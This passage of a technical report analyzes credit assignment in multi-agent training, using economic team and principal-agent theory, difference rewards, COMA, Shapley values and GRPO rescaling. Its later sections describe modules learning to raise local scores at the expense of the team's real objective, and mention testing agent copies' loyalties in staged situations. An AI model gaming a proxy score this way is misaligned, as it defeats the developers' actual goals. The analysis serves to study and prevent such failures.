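In the ten-member example from the previous section, where an effort of a costs a²/2, each member chose an effort of 0.1 under equal shares. If every module instead receives the whole output as its reward, less its own effort cost, an extra unit of effort is worth 1 to it and it chooses an effort of 1. Output returns to 10 and the surplus to 5, the best possible. Every marginal share is now 1, as Holmstrom's theorem requires. A firm that did this with ten people would have to pay out $10 for every extra dollar they produced, but a module's reward is only a number, which the developer can copy to all ten modules.

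Pratt and Zeckhauser describe the general principle as paying each agent the total benefit its action brings to everybody else. The usual drawback is that the payments leave a deficit or surplus that an outsider must absorb. Training has no such deficit because nobody has to fund the reward.

If the modules have no private costs, the argument holds for any task. Let R be the joint reward, which each module receives as its own reward, and suppose that a set of policies, one for each module, achieves the highest possible R. If a module could increase its own reward by changing only its own policy, it would raise R above its maximum, which is impossible. So no module can gain by changing its policy alone, and the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

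The proof also works with effort costs, as long as each module's charge equals the true cost of its effort to the team. If one module then changes its effort, its own reward and the team's surplus change by the same amount, so any policies that maximize the surplus are an equilibrium, however many modules there are.

This argument seems to deserve more weight than the claims about copies. It requires only that the developer control the number each module receives. The modules can be quite different from one another, and each can be as selfish as the economists' worker.

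### Bad equilibria

The proof shows that the best policies are an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria, and training may lead to one of those. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the full payoff. With a penalty of 100 for one kind of mismatch, the payoffs are as follows.

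| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 | B chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **A chooses 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A chooses 3** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

The agents get the highest payoff if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 3. If both choose action 2, they get 2, which is a fifth of the highest payoff. This is also an equilibrium, because either agent would reduce the payoff to 0 by switching alone.

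Claus and Boutilier's agents did not know the payoffs in advance. Each agent kept an estimate Q of each action's value. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it replaced that action's estimate with Q + λ(r − Q), where λ is between 0 and 1. The agents experimented widely at first and then increasingly chose the actions with the highest estimates. While B is still choosing at random, A's average reward is −30 for action 1 or action 3 and about 0.67 for action 2. A therefore moves toward action 2, which makes action 2 the better choice for B as well. In 100 trials at each size of penalty, the agents reached a best outcome less often as the penalty grew.

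Giving some of the agents more information did not solve the problem. These results come from agents that could see their partner's actions and learned a separate value for each pair of actions. They had learned that some pairs were worth 10, but they chose their own actions according to what they expected their partner to do.

Two idle modules whose efforts multiply, as in the earlier example of Z = X₁X₂, are in a similar trap. They could stay idle forever even if each received the full reward. Neither does any work for the other to gain from, so this isn't mutual free riding, although it looks like it.

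Algorithms can escape such traps under some conditions. Wang and Sandholm's *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* presented the first algorithm guaranteed to reach a best equilibrium in any game of this common-reward type, including games with many successive situations. The agents estimate the value of every combination of actions, then treat those close to the best estimate as worth 1 and all others as worth 0. This removes the reward for settling on a mediocre equilibrium. The definition of "close" tightens as the estimates improve.

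The guarantee requires the agents to observe one another's actions and to keep trying every combination. Ten modules with ten actions each have ten billion combinations in each situation, so this is impractical for a large team. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* later gave a formal guarantee for agents that learn independently, without observing one another's actions. A guarantee of eventual convergence is still little help to a developer whose training budget runs out before the agents converge.

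### Charging the wrong price for effort

The full-reward argument also assumed that each module's effort cost was correct. In the example, a module with no effort cost would work as hard as it could, however little the extra output was worth. Developers have a similar reason to penalize long answers or many turns, because the company pays for the computing time.

Suppose the developer sets the penalty at c times the true cost. A module that receives the full output then has a training objective of

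x − c × aᵢ²/2

where x is total output and aᵢ is the module's effort. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to the first term and subtracts c × aᵢ through the second, so the module stops at an effort of 1/c. If the penalty is twice the true cost, effort is 0.5. The number of modules does not appear in the answer, so a team of a thousand would hold back exactly as much as one module working alone.

This is shirking in the sense that the module does less than is best for the team because its objective rewards it for doing less. It is not free riding, since the module's own reward falls by the full amount of the lost output. The remedy is to correct the penalty, and closer monitoring would achieve nothing.

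In this example, setting the penalty for effort too low does more damage than setting it too high. A penalty of twice the true cost reduces the ten-module team's surplus from 5 to 3.75. A penalty of half the true cost makes each module work at an effort of 2, which produces 2 units of output at a true cost of 2 and leaves no surplus. A developer who is unsure of the right penalty should therefore err toward one that makes modules work slightly too little. Developers will often be unsure, because they must decide how many points on a task a thousand words of reasoning are worth.

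### Rescaling the reward

A penalty that is correct for one module can become wrong as the team grows if the training method rescales the reward. Some methods divide rewards by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, so that tasks with large scores do not dominate training. The following calculation of how this rescaling affects effort is original to this report.

Let each module contribute aᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The noise is independent from one module to the next. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent noises add up, so the output of n modules has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. If the developer divides the output by this amount and leaves the effort penalty alone, each module's objective is

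x / (σ√n) − aᵢ²/2

An extra unit of effort now adds only 1/(σ√n) to the rescaled reward, while the penalty still rises at a rate of aᵢ. The module stops where the two are equal:

aᵢ = 1 / (σ√n)

So effort falls in proportion to 1/√n, even though every module receives the full team score. With σ = 1, the arrangements give these levels of effort per module.

| Modules | Equal shares | Full reward | Full reward, penalty doubled | Full reward divided by its standard deviation |
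|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

A hundred modules with a rescaled reward produce a surplus of 9.5 out of a possible 50. They would produce only 0.995 with equal shares, but rescaling, which may look like a technical detail of training, still loses most of the possible surplus.

The result depends on where the noise comes from. If all the modules share the noise, because some tasks are harder than others, the standard deviation grows in proportion to n and effort falls as 1/n, as with equal shares. If the noise comes from the scoring and has a fixed size, adding modules does not change effort. A pass-or-fail score has a standard deviation of at most one half, so dividing by it cannot shrink the reward.

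The developer can also easily avoid this problem by subtracting the effort penalty before dividing, so that both terms shrink together and effort goes back to 1. The calculation therefore matters only for training methods that keep some penalty outside the division. GRPO, as DeepSeek published it in 2024, is one such method. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of attempts, and separately penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. The drift penalty could act like an effort penalty on a module that has to change a great deal before it becomes useful, though it doesn't penalize effort directly.

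Groves's model shows why this is easy to overlook. He assumed that any positive fraction of the payoff would fully motivate an employee, although he conceded that a larger fraction might reasonably be expected to motivate more. The size of the fraction doesn't matter in his model because decisions carry no penalty for the employee. Once there is a fixed penalty on effort, how much a module does depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty.

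### Copies with different roles

The full-reward argument applies to modules trained on a joint score. Many teams of language model agents were never trained this way, so the claim that they share a goal depends on the agents being copies of one model.

A reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives* distinguishes four degrees of being a copy: programs that are identical in every bit, programs that share a network and part of their memory, programs that share only the network, and programs whose networks have a common ancestor but have since trained separately. A typical team of language model agents shares a network and little else. For example, one copy may have the source files and instructions to write code, while another has a list of past failures and instructions to test the code.

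If the copies differ only in what they have read, they are close to a team in Radner's sense. They may disagree about whether the code works, but they can settle this by exchanging information. The main question is how much communication is worth the resources it uses.

Instructions can also give copies different aims. Suppose the coder has orders to finish by noon and the tester has orders to find as many faults as possible. If the tester finds a trivial fault at 11:50, reporting it serves the tester's instructions but obstructs the coder's, and the company probably wants at most one of those instructions to prevail. The two agents have the same weights, but a language model's weights determine how it responds to its context, and the two contexts contain different instructions. The conflict is even clearer between copies that serve different users. A company may sometimes want such a conflict,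 as when it appoints an auditor, but it can't then assume that the agents will cooperate automatically.

Experience could also give copies different motives. Shulman expected the motives of brain emulations to change in this way, and proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from a saved state. This is much easier with a language model, because a developer can begin a new session. But the new copy lacks whatever the old one learned on the job, and Patel's automated firm depends on keeping that knowledge, because the central AI repeatedly absorbs what its copies have learned. Shulman proposed saving a new state once a copy had learned what it needed, and using staged situations and direct inspection to check the loyalties of copies made from a saved state. A developer could test a team of language model agents in a similar way, by putting a copy in each role and observing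 what it does when following its instructions would make the team's result worse.

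## The view that the problem is noise in the shared reward

Many researchers in multi-agent learning explain a module's poor contribution by noise in the shared reward, without referring to motives. Even if a module would gain by contributing more, as it does when it receives the full joint reward, it may be unable to tell which of its actions help, because the reward also depends on what all the other modules do.

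Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare this problem to stock options. Options reward every employee when the company does well, but they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees have a hard time seeing how their own actions affect the share price. An economist could also explain this by free riding, since each employee of a large company typically owns a tiny part of it. The two explanations imply different remedies. Giving an employee a hundred times as many options would strengthen the incentive, but it would not make the employee's effect on the share price any easier to see.

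### How many trials a module needs

Suppose each of n modules adds an independent contribution, with a variance of 1, to the shared reward. One module chooses between two actions, and the better one raises its average contribution by 0.5. The module tries each action m times and compares the average rewards.

The reward as a whole has a variance of n. An average of m rewards therefore has a variance of n/m, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2n/m. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. If the true difference of 0.5 has to equal two standard errors, then

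0.5 = 2 × √(2n/m)

and so m = 32n. A module working alone needs 32 trials of each action, while a module in a team of a hundred needs 3,200. The better action is worth the same in both cases, but in the larger team the variation of 99 other modules obscures it. If the module could observe its own contribution, 32 trials of each action would be enough in a team of any size.

The modules can all experiment at once, each choosing between its two actions by coin toss in every trial. After 6,400 trials, each of a hundred modules has tried each of its actions about 3,200 times. Each module can then use the same 6,400 rewards to compare the average reward for its two actions. The other modules' choices are mixed about equally under both actions, so they favor neither. A team of n modules therefore needs about 64n trials. If the modules experimented one at a time, each would need 64n trials, for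 a total of 64n², or 640,000 for a hundred modules.

Modules that learn at the same time do add a little noise to the shared reward. A coin toss between two actions whose values differ by 0.5 has a variance of 0.0625, so a teammate that is experimenting adds about 6% more variance than one that keeps to a single action. With a hundred modules, this raises the number of trials needed for each action from 3,200 to about 3,400.

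A test at two standard errors also leaves each module with about a 2% chance of preferring the worse action. Reducing the chance that even one module makes this mistake to 2% takes about three times as many trials for a team of a hundred modules and five times as many for a team of ten thousand. This factor grows only with the logarithm of the team's size.

Whether 6,400 trials are a serious obstacle depends on how long each one takes. A simple simulated game may take a fraction of a second, but a team of language model agents that spends an hour on each task would need almost nine months for all 6,400, unless the developer ran many copies of the team in parallel.

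Noise has different effects from shirking. An excessive effort penalty pushes a module toward doing less, and further training makes this more certain. Noise can push a module in either direction, and its influence shrinks as trials accumulate. The two can still look alike early in training, when a module that began by contributing little has not yet learned to contribute more.

### Measurements of the noise

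Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how noise grows with team size in a game where agents assign demand to resources of different capacities and share a penalty for congestion. The variance of each agent's gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. They call this growth almost linear, although the variance rose about 640-fold while the team grew 300-fold.

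*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies the problem in teams of small language models. Each agent answered a school mathematics question, a router picked one of the answers, and every agent received the score for that answer. If there are nine agents and the router picks at random, an agent's score depends on another agent's answer eight times out of nine.

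Ben-Gal and Tong compared this shared score with a signal that subtracts an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent. In one agent role, the signal had 41% as much noise as the shared score in teams of three, 15% in teams of six and 9% in teams of nine. Signals of this kind did not improve training in teams of three, but in teams of nine, agents trained on the quieter signal beat agents trained on the shared score in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the best learning rate for the shared score, four of the ten agents trained on that score ended up clearly worse than before training, while none of those trained on the quieter signal did.

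This is good evidence for the noise explanation, because both signals pushed the agents in the same direction on average. The agents being compared also had the same role in the same team, so they had the same teammates and saw the same scores. But the agents never interacted, and a router that picks at random makes the shared score unusually noisy.

### Bagnell and Ng's limit

Learning from a total can be slow even when nothing is random. Bagnell and Ng proved this in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005) with a simple problem in which each of n agents chooses once between two actions. The right action earns a local reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, but the learning method receives only the average of these rewards.

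The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of results. A learning method with no randomness ends with one policy for each sequence, so it has at most that many policies to end with. (The proof extends to methods that use randomness.) There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of right actions, and any one policy is nearly correct for only a small fraction of them. With too few trials, the method cannot have a good policy for every pattern. To come within 5% of the best result on the hardest pattern, it needs at least

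(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is only seven trials for a hundred agents and about 2,800 for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights that may need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, but this figure leaves out the logarithm and the constant. The agents can in fact solve the problem in n + 1 trials, by starting with any set of actions, switching one agent at a time and checking whether the average rises. In the noisy example above, a hundred modules needed 6,400 trials, so at that size noise would be a far larger obstacle than this limit.

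Bagnell and Ng also proved that the number of trials can grow as slowly as log n if the learning method receives every local reward. This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The joint reward is the average of the local rewards.
- Each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbors, and the developer knows which ones.
- Exploration tries every action often enough in every local situation.

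The method uses the trials to estimate how each neighborhood behaves, then calculates the best policy for the whole team, which may take a lot of computing. It uses the agents' local rewards only as measurements, not as goals for the agents to pursue.

In another experiment, agents rebooted failing computers in a ring, where one failure made neighboring failures more likely. When REINFORCE used the global reward, the number of examples it needed grew roughly in line with the number of agents. That number stayed about the same, even with more than 100 agents, when it used rewards from each agent's neighborhood instead. In this experiment the agents did pursue the local rewards, which does not guarantee the best joint result.

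Bagnell and Ng's limit applies to every method that learns from the total reward alone, including methods that use the total to estimate individual contributions. A method can get below the limit only if it has additional information, such as a simulator or knowledge of how the modules affect one another.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy gives module i the reward

Dᵢ = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

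where R is the joint result, aᵢ is the module's action, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and cᵢ is a fixed default action. They call this the "wonderful life utility," after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

If the other modules keep their actions, a change in one module's action raises this reward exactly when it raises the joint result. Suppose the module switches from aᵢ to bᵢ. The second term does not depend on the module's action, so it stays the same. Dᵢ therefore changes by R(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which is the change in the joint result. The same proof works for any other subtracted term that does not depend on the module's action.

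In the noisy example, the subtraction cancels the other modules' contributions and reduces the variance from n to 1, so 32 trials of each action are enough in a team of any size. This works only if the other modules' random variation is the same in both terms. If the developer obtains the second term from a fresh run in which their contributions come out differently, their noise enters twice and the variance is 2n − 1, almost double that of the shared reward.

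In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested the difference reward on 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors added x × e^(−x/6) to the joint reward, an amount that is greatest with six visitors and almost zero when the bar is packed. The agents learned from the whole joint reward, an equal share of their own night's reward, or the difference reward.

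On a night with 24 visitors, the night's reward is about 0.44. An equal share gives each visitor 0.018, even though the night's reward would be 0.50 with one fewer visitor. The difference reward is about −0.06, so the agent can learn that its visit did harm. The agent can calculate it from the attendance on its own night alone.

When the agents received equal shares, the joint reward was low and fell over time. When each agent received the whole joint reward, they eventually reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted, they took five times as long. The whole joint reward corrected the wrong incentive that equal shares had created, but it gave each agent a weak signal. The experiment shows that noise can seriously slow a team down even when its members have no reason to free-ride.

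The difference reward requires a simulator or a known formula for the joint result, and a separate calculation for each module. The developer must also choose the default action. A poor choice can leave more noise in the reward, though it does not change the reward's direction. Wolpert and Tumer report that a default close to the module's average behavior usually works much better than treating the module as absent.

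They also point out that, in general, a reward cannot both align every module with the joint result and be completely unaffected by the other modules. For example, if Z = X₁X₂ and the default effort is zero, the first module's difference reward is X₁X₂, which still changes whenever the second module changes its effort.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition estimates each module's part from ordinary records of the team's actions and rewards, without a simulator. In the simplest version, VDN (value decomposition networks), each module has a network that gives a score Qᵢ(aᵢ) to each of its actions. Training adjusts the networks together until the sum of their scores predicts the joint result:

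Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

Each module then takes the action with its own highest score. If the sum is accurate, these separate choices also give the highest joint result, because no score depends on another module's action. A later method, QMIX, allows any way of combining the scores as long as raising one module's score never lowers the total.

Yang and Liu note that these methods fail on tasks that violate their assumptions. One example is Claus and Boutilier's game with a penalty of 100 for one kind of mismatch. The additive formula that best fits all nine outcomes predicts about −40 when both agents choose action 1 and about 21 when both choose action 2. The agents therefore choose action 2 and get a reward of 2 instead of 10. QMIX cannot represent this game either, because whether action 1 is better than action 3 for one agent depends on the other agent's action.

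*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) applies an additive formula to teams whose members act in a fixed order, including teams of language models. A single regression on one batch of runs estimates every agent's credit, so all the agents can learn from the same runs. In a test with 16 agents and known correct credits, the squared error of the estimates was 30 times lower than when every agent received the shared reward. The estimates become less reliable as the true reward departs from the formula, although the developer can add terms for pairs of agents.

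A regression can remove only the noise that the recorded actions explain, such as the variation that arises when a teammate sometimes takes a different action. If a teammate's contribution varies by chance while its action stays the same, as in the 32n calculation, the noise remains and the number of trials still grows with n.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method called COMA that replaces the simulator with a learned critic. During training, the critic receives the state of the environment, s, and every module's action, and it learns to predict the joint result, Q. For each module, COMA then calculates

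Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) × Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over all the actions b the module could have taken, each weighted by the probability πᵢ(b) that its policy gives it. The other modules' actions stay fixed.

Suppose a module chooses action 1 with probability 0.7 and action 2 with probability 0.3. Given what the other modules did, the critic predicts a joint result of 10 for action 1 and 6 for action 2. The baseline is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Action 1 therefore gets a credit of 1.2 and action 2 gets −2.8. If a chance event in another module raised both predictions by 50, the baseline would also rise by 50 and the credits would not change.

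COMA avoids having to choose a default action by comparing the module's action with its own average behavior. Wolpert and Tumer had already considered this comparison, but found it awkward to use as a reward because the average changes whenever the module's policy does. In policy-gradient training this does no harm. The baseline contributes to the average gradient only through

Σ_b πᵢ(b) × ∇ log πᵢ(b) = ∇ Σ_b πᵢ(b) = ∇ 1 = 0

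so it reduces noise without changing the average direction of training.

The critic takes the other modules' actions as input and produces one prediction for each action the module in question could take. This keeps the calculation manageable, because the critic does not need an output for every combination of actions. The developer needs the critic only during training, and afterward each module acts on what it can observe itself. On a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft, COMA performed significantly better on average than other methods with separate policies and learned critics.

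COMA relies on having every module's actions available during training and on the critic's predictions being accurate. The critic learns from the same shared reward that the modules would otherwise learn from directly, so Bagnell and Ng's limit still applies. Yang and Liu argue that even with methods like this, noise from other agents still grows with the size of the team.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that an inaccurate baseline still leaves the average direction of training correct if the developer subtracts it from the actual reward and it does not depend on the module's own action. COMA instead subtracts the baseline from the critic's prediction of the reward. If the critic wrongly favors one of the module's actions, training can push the module toward that action however many trials it gets.

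### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. Its calculation starts with an empty team, adds the modules one at a time, and records how much the result changes when each one joins. This change depends on which modules are already on the team, so each module's credit is its average change over every possible order of joining.

In this example, a coder, a tester and a debugger work on 20 programming tasks. The coder completes 6 alone, 12 with the tester, and 18 with both the tester and the debugger. The debugger works only from the tester's reports, so the coder and debugger complete 6 without the tester. No team without the coder completes any. Each row of the table shows how many tasks each module adds when the modules join in a particular order.

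| Order of joining | Coder | Tester | Debugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, tester, debugger | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coder, debugger, tester | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, debugger | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Tester, debugger, coder | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Debugger, coder, tester | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Debugger, tester, coder | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **11** | **5** | **2** |

The Shapley values add up to 18, the team's actual result. Removing one module at a time from the full team would instead give contributions of 18, 12 and 6, which add up to 36.

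Credits that add up to the team's total are useful for dividing a payment, but training does not require them, and using them can favor the worse behavior. Suppose a coder can write in two styles. With the first, it completes 6 tasks alone and 8 with a tester. With the second, it completes none alone and 10 with a tester. The tester alone completes none. The coder's Shapley value is (6 + 8)/2 = 7 for the first style and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for the second, so a coder trained on it would learn the first. But the two always work together, and together they complete more tasks with the second style. The difference reward, with the coder's absence as the default, is 8 for the first style and 10 for the second, so it favors the second.

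This happens because the Shapley value gives weight to smaller teams that the developer never intends to run. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the problem disappears if the calculation replaces each absent agent with the average of what that agent would do under its current policy, instead of deleting it. This version also works for a chain of agents that would break down if one of them were missing.

The exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the team. Three modules have eight subsets, while twenty have more than a million, so large teams require an estimate from a sample of orders.

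### Passing a gradient back through the system

If the whole system is differentiable, the developer can avoid most of this noise without estimating contributions. Suppose the joint result is f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ, and module i's adjustable numbers, θᵢ, affect only fᵢ. Then

∂R/∂θᵢ = ∂fᵢ/∂θᵢ

because the slope of every other term with respect to θᵢ is zero. The other modules' contributions drop out, however much they vary. Under REINFORCE, by contrast, the whole sum multiplies the module's update, so all n contributions add noise. When modules interact, as in Z = X₁X₂, the slope does depend on the others, but it is still the module's correct local effect given what they are doing.

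Yang and Liu used part of this idea in systems that are not fully differentiable. Their method uses an engineering model that recommends an efficient state, such as a balanced load across a set of servers. It measures the distance between the actual and recommended states, differentiates this distance with respect to each agent's action, and mixes the result into the ordinary policy gradient. In the congestion game, the variance of this additional signal leveled off at about 2 with a hundred or more agents.

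In a task where agents assigned computing jobs to servers, Yang and Liu's method performed about as well as two standard methods when teams had two agents. With ten agents, it reached a reward of −9.7, compared with about −29 for both standard methods, even though they had 2.5 times as many training episodes. The method requires a recommended state that lies in the right direction and a formula for how each action changes the system, which few people could write for a team that produces a legal brief.

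Some knowledge of a system's structure can help even without derivatives. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds how much noise a developer can remove from a module's signal by omitting the terms that the module cannot affect. The reduction grows in proportion to the number of agents left out. This does part of what backpropagation does automatically, and it requires knowing which modules are unconnected.

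### Longer runs

A long run creates the same problem for a single module, because its many decisions all share one final score. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, observes that when every decision in a language model team's run gets the same credit, the useful signal for each decision tends to weaken as the run gets longer. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call on the third turn that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

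Zhang offers this as a qualitative observation, without a proof or a rate, because the rate depends on the noise in each task. The weakening comes from the other decisions' influence on the score, not from dividing the reward among the decisions, since methods such as GRPO apply the full adjusted score to each one. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks but not the variation in what the agents do from one attempt to the next.

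Let n now be the number of decisions in a run, and suppose the run passes if their contributions add up to more than a threshold, which happens about half the time. An action that contributes an extra 0.5 then raises the chance of passing by roughly 0.2/√n, which is 2 percentage points for a run of 100 decisions and about half a point for a run of 1,500. Detecting this effect at two standard errors takes about 50n trials of each action, or 5,000 for the shorter run and 75,000 for the longer one. This is more than the 32n in the earlier calculation because a pass-or-fail score discards information about how good the run was.

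Zhang finds that academic researchers mostly test their training methods on runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot AI has reported runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps with as many as 100 subagents for its Kimi K2.5 system. Zhang warns that the academic results may therefore overstate how well credit assignment would work at the scale of deployed systems.

Real decisions vary much more in importance than those in the calculation. Zhang gives the example of a critic warning that a plan will not work, where that single message turns a 1,500-step run from failure to success. If such a message raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, a developer could detect the effect with fewer than ten trials with the message and fewer than ten without it. But a team of language model agents seldom reaches the same situation twice, so the developer may get only one trial unless they can rerun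 the team from that point.

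## The view that modules will optimize local scores instead of the joint result

A developer can avoid most of the noise that other modules add to a shared reward by scoring each module on its own behavior, for instance by counting the functions a coding module writes or the subtasks a research module finishes. But a module can often raise this local score without helping the team.

In the earlier example of a hundred modules, a module needed 3,200 trials of each action to learn from the joint reward which action added 0.5 more to the team's output. Suppose the developer instead uses a local score that has a variance of 1 and is 0.5 higher, on average, for the worse action. The module now needs only 32 trials of each action to learn which one scores higher, but that is the worse action, and more training makes the module more likely to choose it.

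Something similar happened to the agents in the bar experiment that received equal shares of their own night's reward.

### A score for one of two tasks

Suppose a module has 10 turns to divide between writing functions and documenting them for a second module that will use them. It writes one function per turn. If it spends x turns writing and y turns documenting, the joint result is Z = xy, because the second module needs both the functions and the documentation. The best split is 5 turns on each, which gives 25. If the developer rewards only the number of functions, the module spends all 10 turns writing and the joint result is 0.

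A developer may also add the local score to the joint result, making the module's reward Z + λx, where λ is the bonus per function. Since y = 10 − x, the reward equals 10x − x² + λx. For bonuses up to 10, it is greatest at x = 5 + λ/2, where the joint result is 25 − λ²/4.

| Bonus per function (λ) | Turns writing | Turns documenting | Joint result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
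| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The loss grows with the square of the bonus, because a small departure from the best split barely reduces the joint result. A bonus of 1 reduces output by 1%, and a bonus of 10 reduces it to zero. A developer might gladly accept the 1% loss in return for much faster training.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model

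Economists have studied the same problem in human jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. The paper also mentions a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

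In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of the results. Pay is a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. A higher rate makes the worker work harder on the measured task and draws effort away from the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best rate of incentive pay can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure the contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and don't mind how they divide their time within that amount. On a fixed wage, the contractor therefore follows the homeowner's instructions about what to attend to. With any positive rate for punctuality, the contractor gains by putting all their effort into punctuality,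 which makes the job worthless. A negative rate fails too, because the contractor then makes no effort to be punctual.

The contractor reacts more strongly than the coding module, which barely changed its behavior when the bonus was 1. The module's reward included the joint result, so each turn it took from documentation lowered that part of its reward, whereas the contractor gets no share of the value of the finished house. A developer can therefore tolerate much more error in the local scores when every module's reward includes the joint result than when local scores replace it.

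When the worker does some of each task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The worker's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement.

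Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, which corresponds to r = 0, so α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. Suppose both tasks are worth 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The best rate is then 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should penalize the measured task, even though it is useful, because it takes so much effort away from the more useful unmeasured one. If the two tasks help each other, as when practice at one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is above 1.

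The formula also shows that measuring one task more accurately doesn't solve the problem. Even when σ² = 0, the best rate depends on the value of the task that nobody can measure.

A fixed wage has no direct equivalent in training. A module that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average reward from each reward, which would leave zero. The nearest equivalent is to stop training the module and rely on its instructions and on however well its earlier training taught it to follow them.

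Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured task, or can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another. The first employee should then have strong incentives and the second weak ones, even if the two are equally able. A developer with several copies of one model could do this easily, by rewarding one copy for passing tests and having another write the documentation with no local score. Dividing the work would not help when a single module has to do the tasks together, such as writing code that is both fast and easy to read.

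For team production, they warn against rewarding people for individual projects if those people also do team work in which their contributions are hard to assess. People may then shift their attention to their own projects. This differs from free riding as a cause of low effort on the joint work, because a member could neglect that work while working as hard as anyone. A larger share of the team's output would help only if it outweighed the reward for the individual project.

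The evidence from firms fits the model reasonably well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents, where each person's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a sales bonus would lead a manager who doesn't own the restaurant to neglect its long-term value. But the firms chose these arrangements themselves, so other differences between the groups being compared could also explain the pattern.

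### Scores that are right on average

A score can also mislead a module that has only one kind of work to do. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that pay based on something other than the employer's objective will not generally produce the best effort, even if the worker does not mind risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's description of the model, the worker responds to the measure by putting effort into the wrong situations.

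Suppose a debugging module works on two faults. Each unit of effort on either fault raises the joint result by 1, and an effort of a has a true cost of a²/2. The developer scores the module by the number of tests it repairs. Many tests cover the first fault, so each unit of effort on it raises the score by 2, but no test covers the second, so effort on it does not change the score. Averaged over the two faults, a unit of effort raises the score by 1, as much as it raises the joint result.

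The best choice is an effort of 1 on each fault, which gives an output of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. A module that receives the score minus its effort cost chooses an effort of 2 on the fault with tests and 0 on the other. Output is still 2, but the cost rises to 2 and the surplus falls to 0. The best weight the developer can put on the score is half the original, which leads the module to choose efforts of 1 and 0 and gives a surplus of 0.5.

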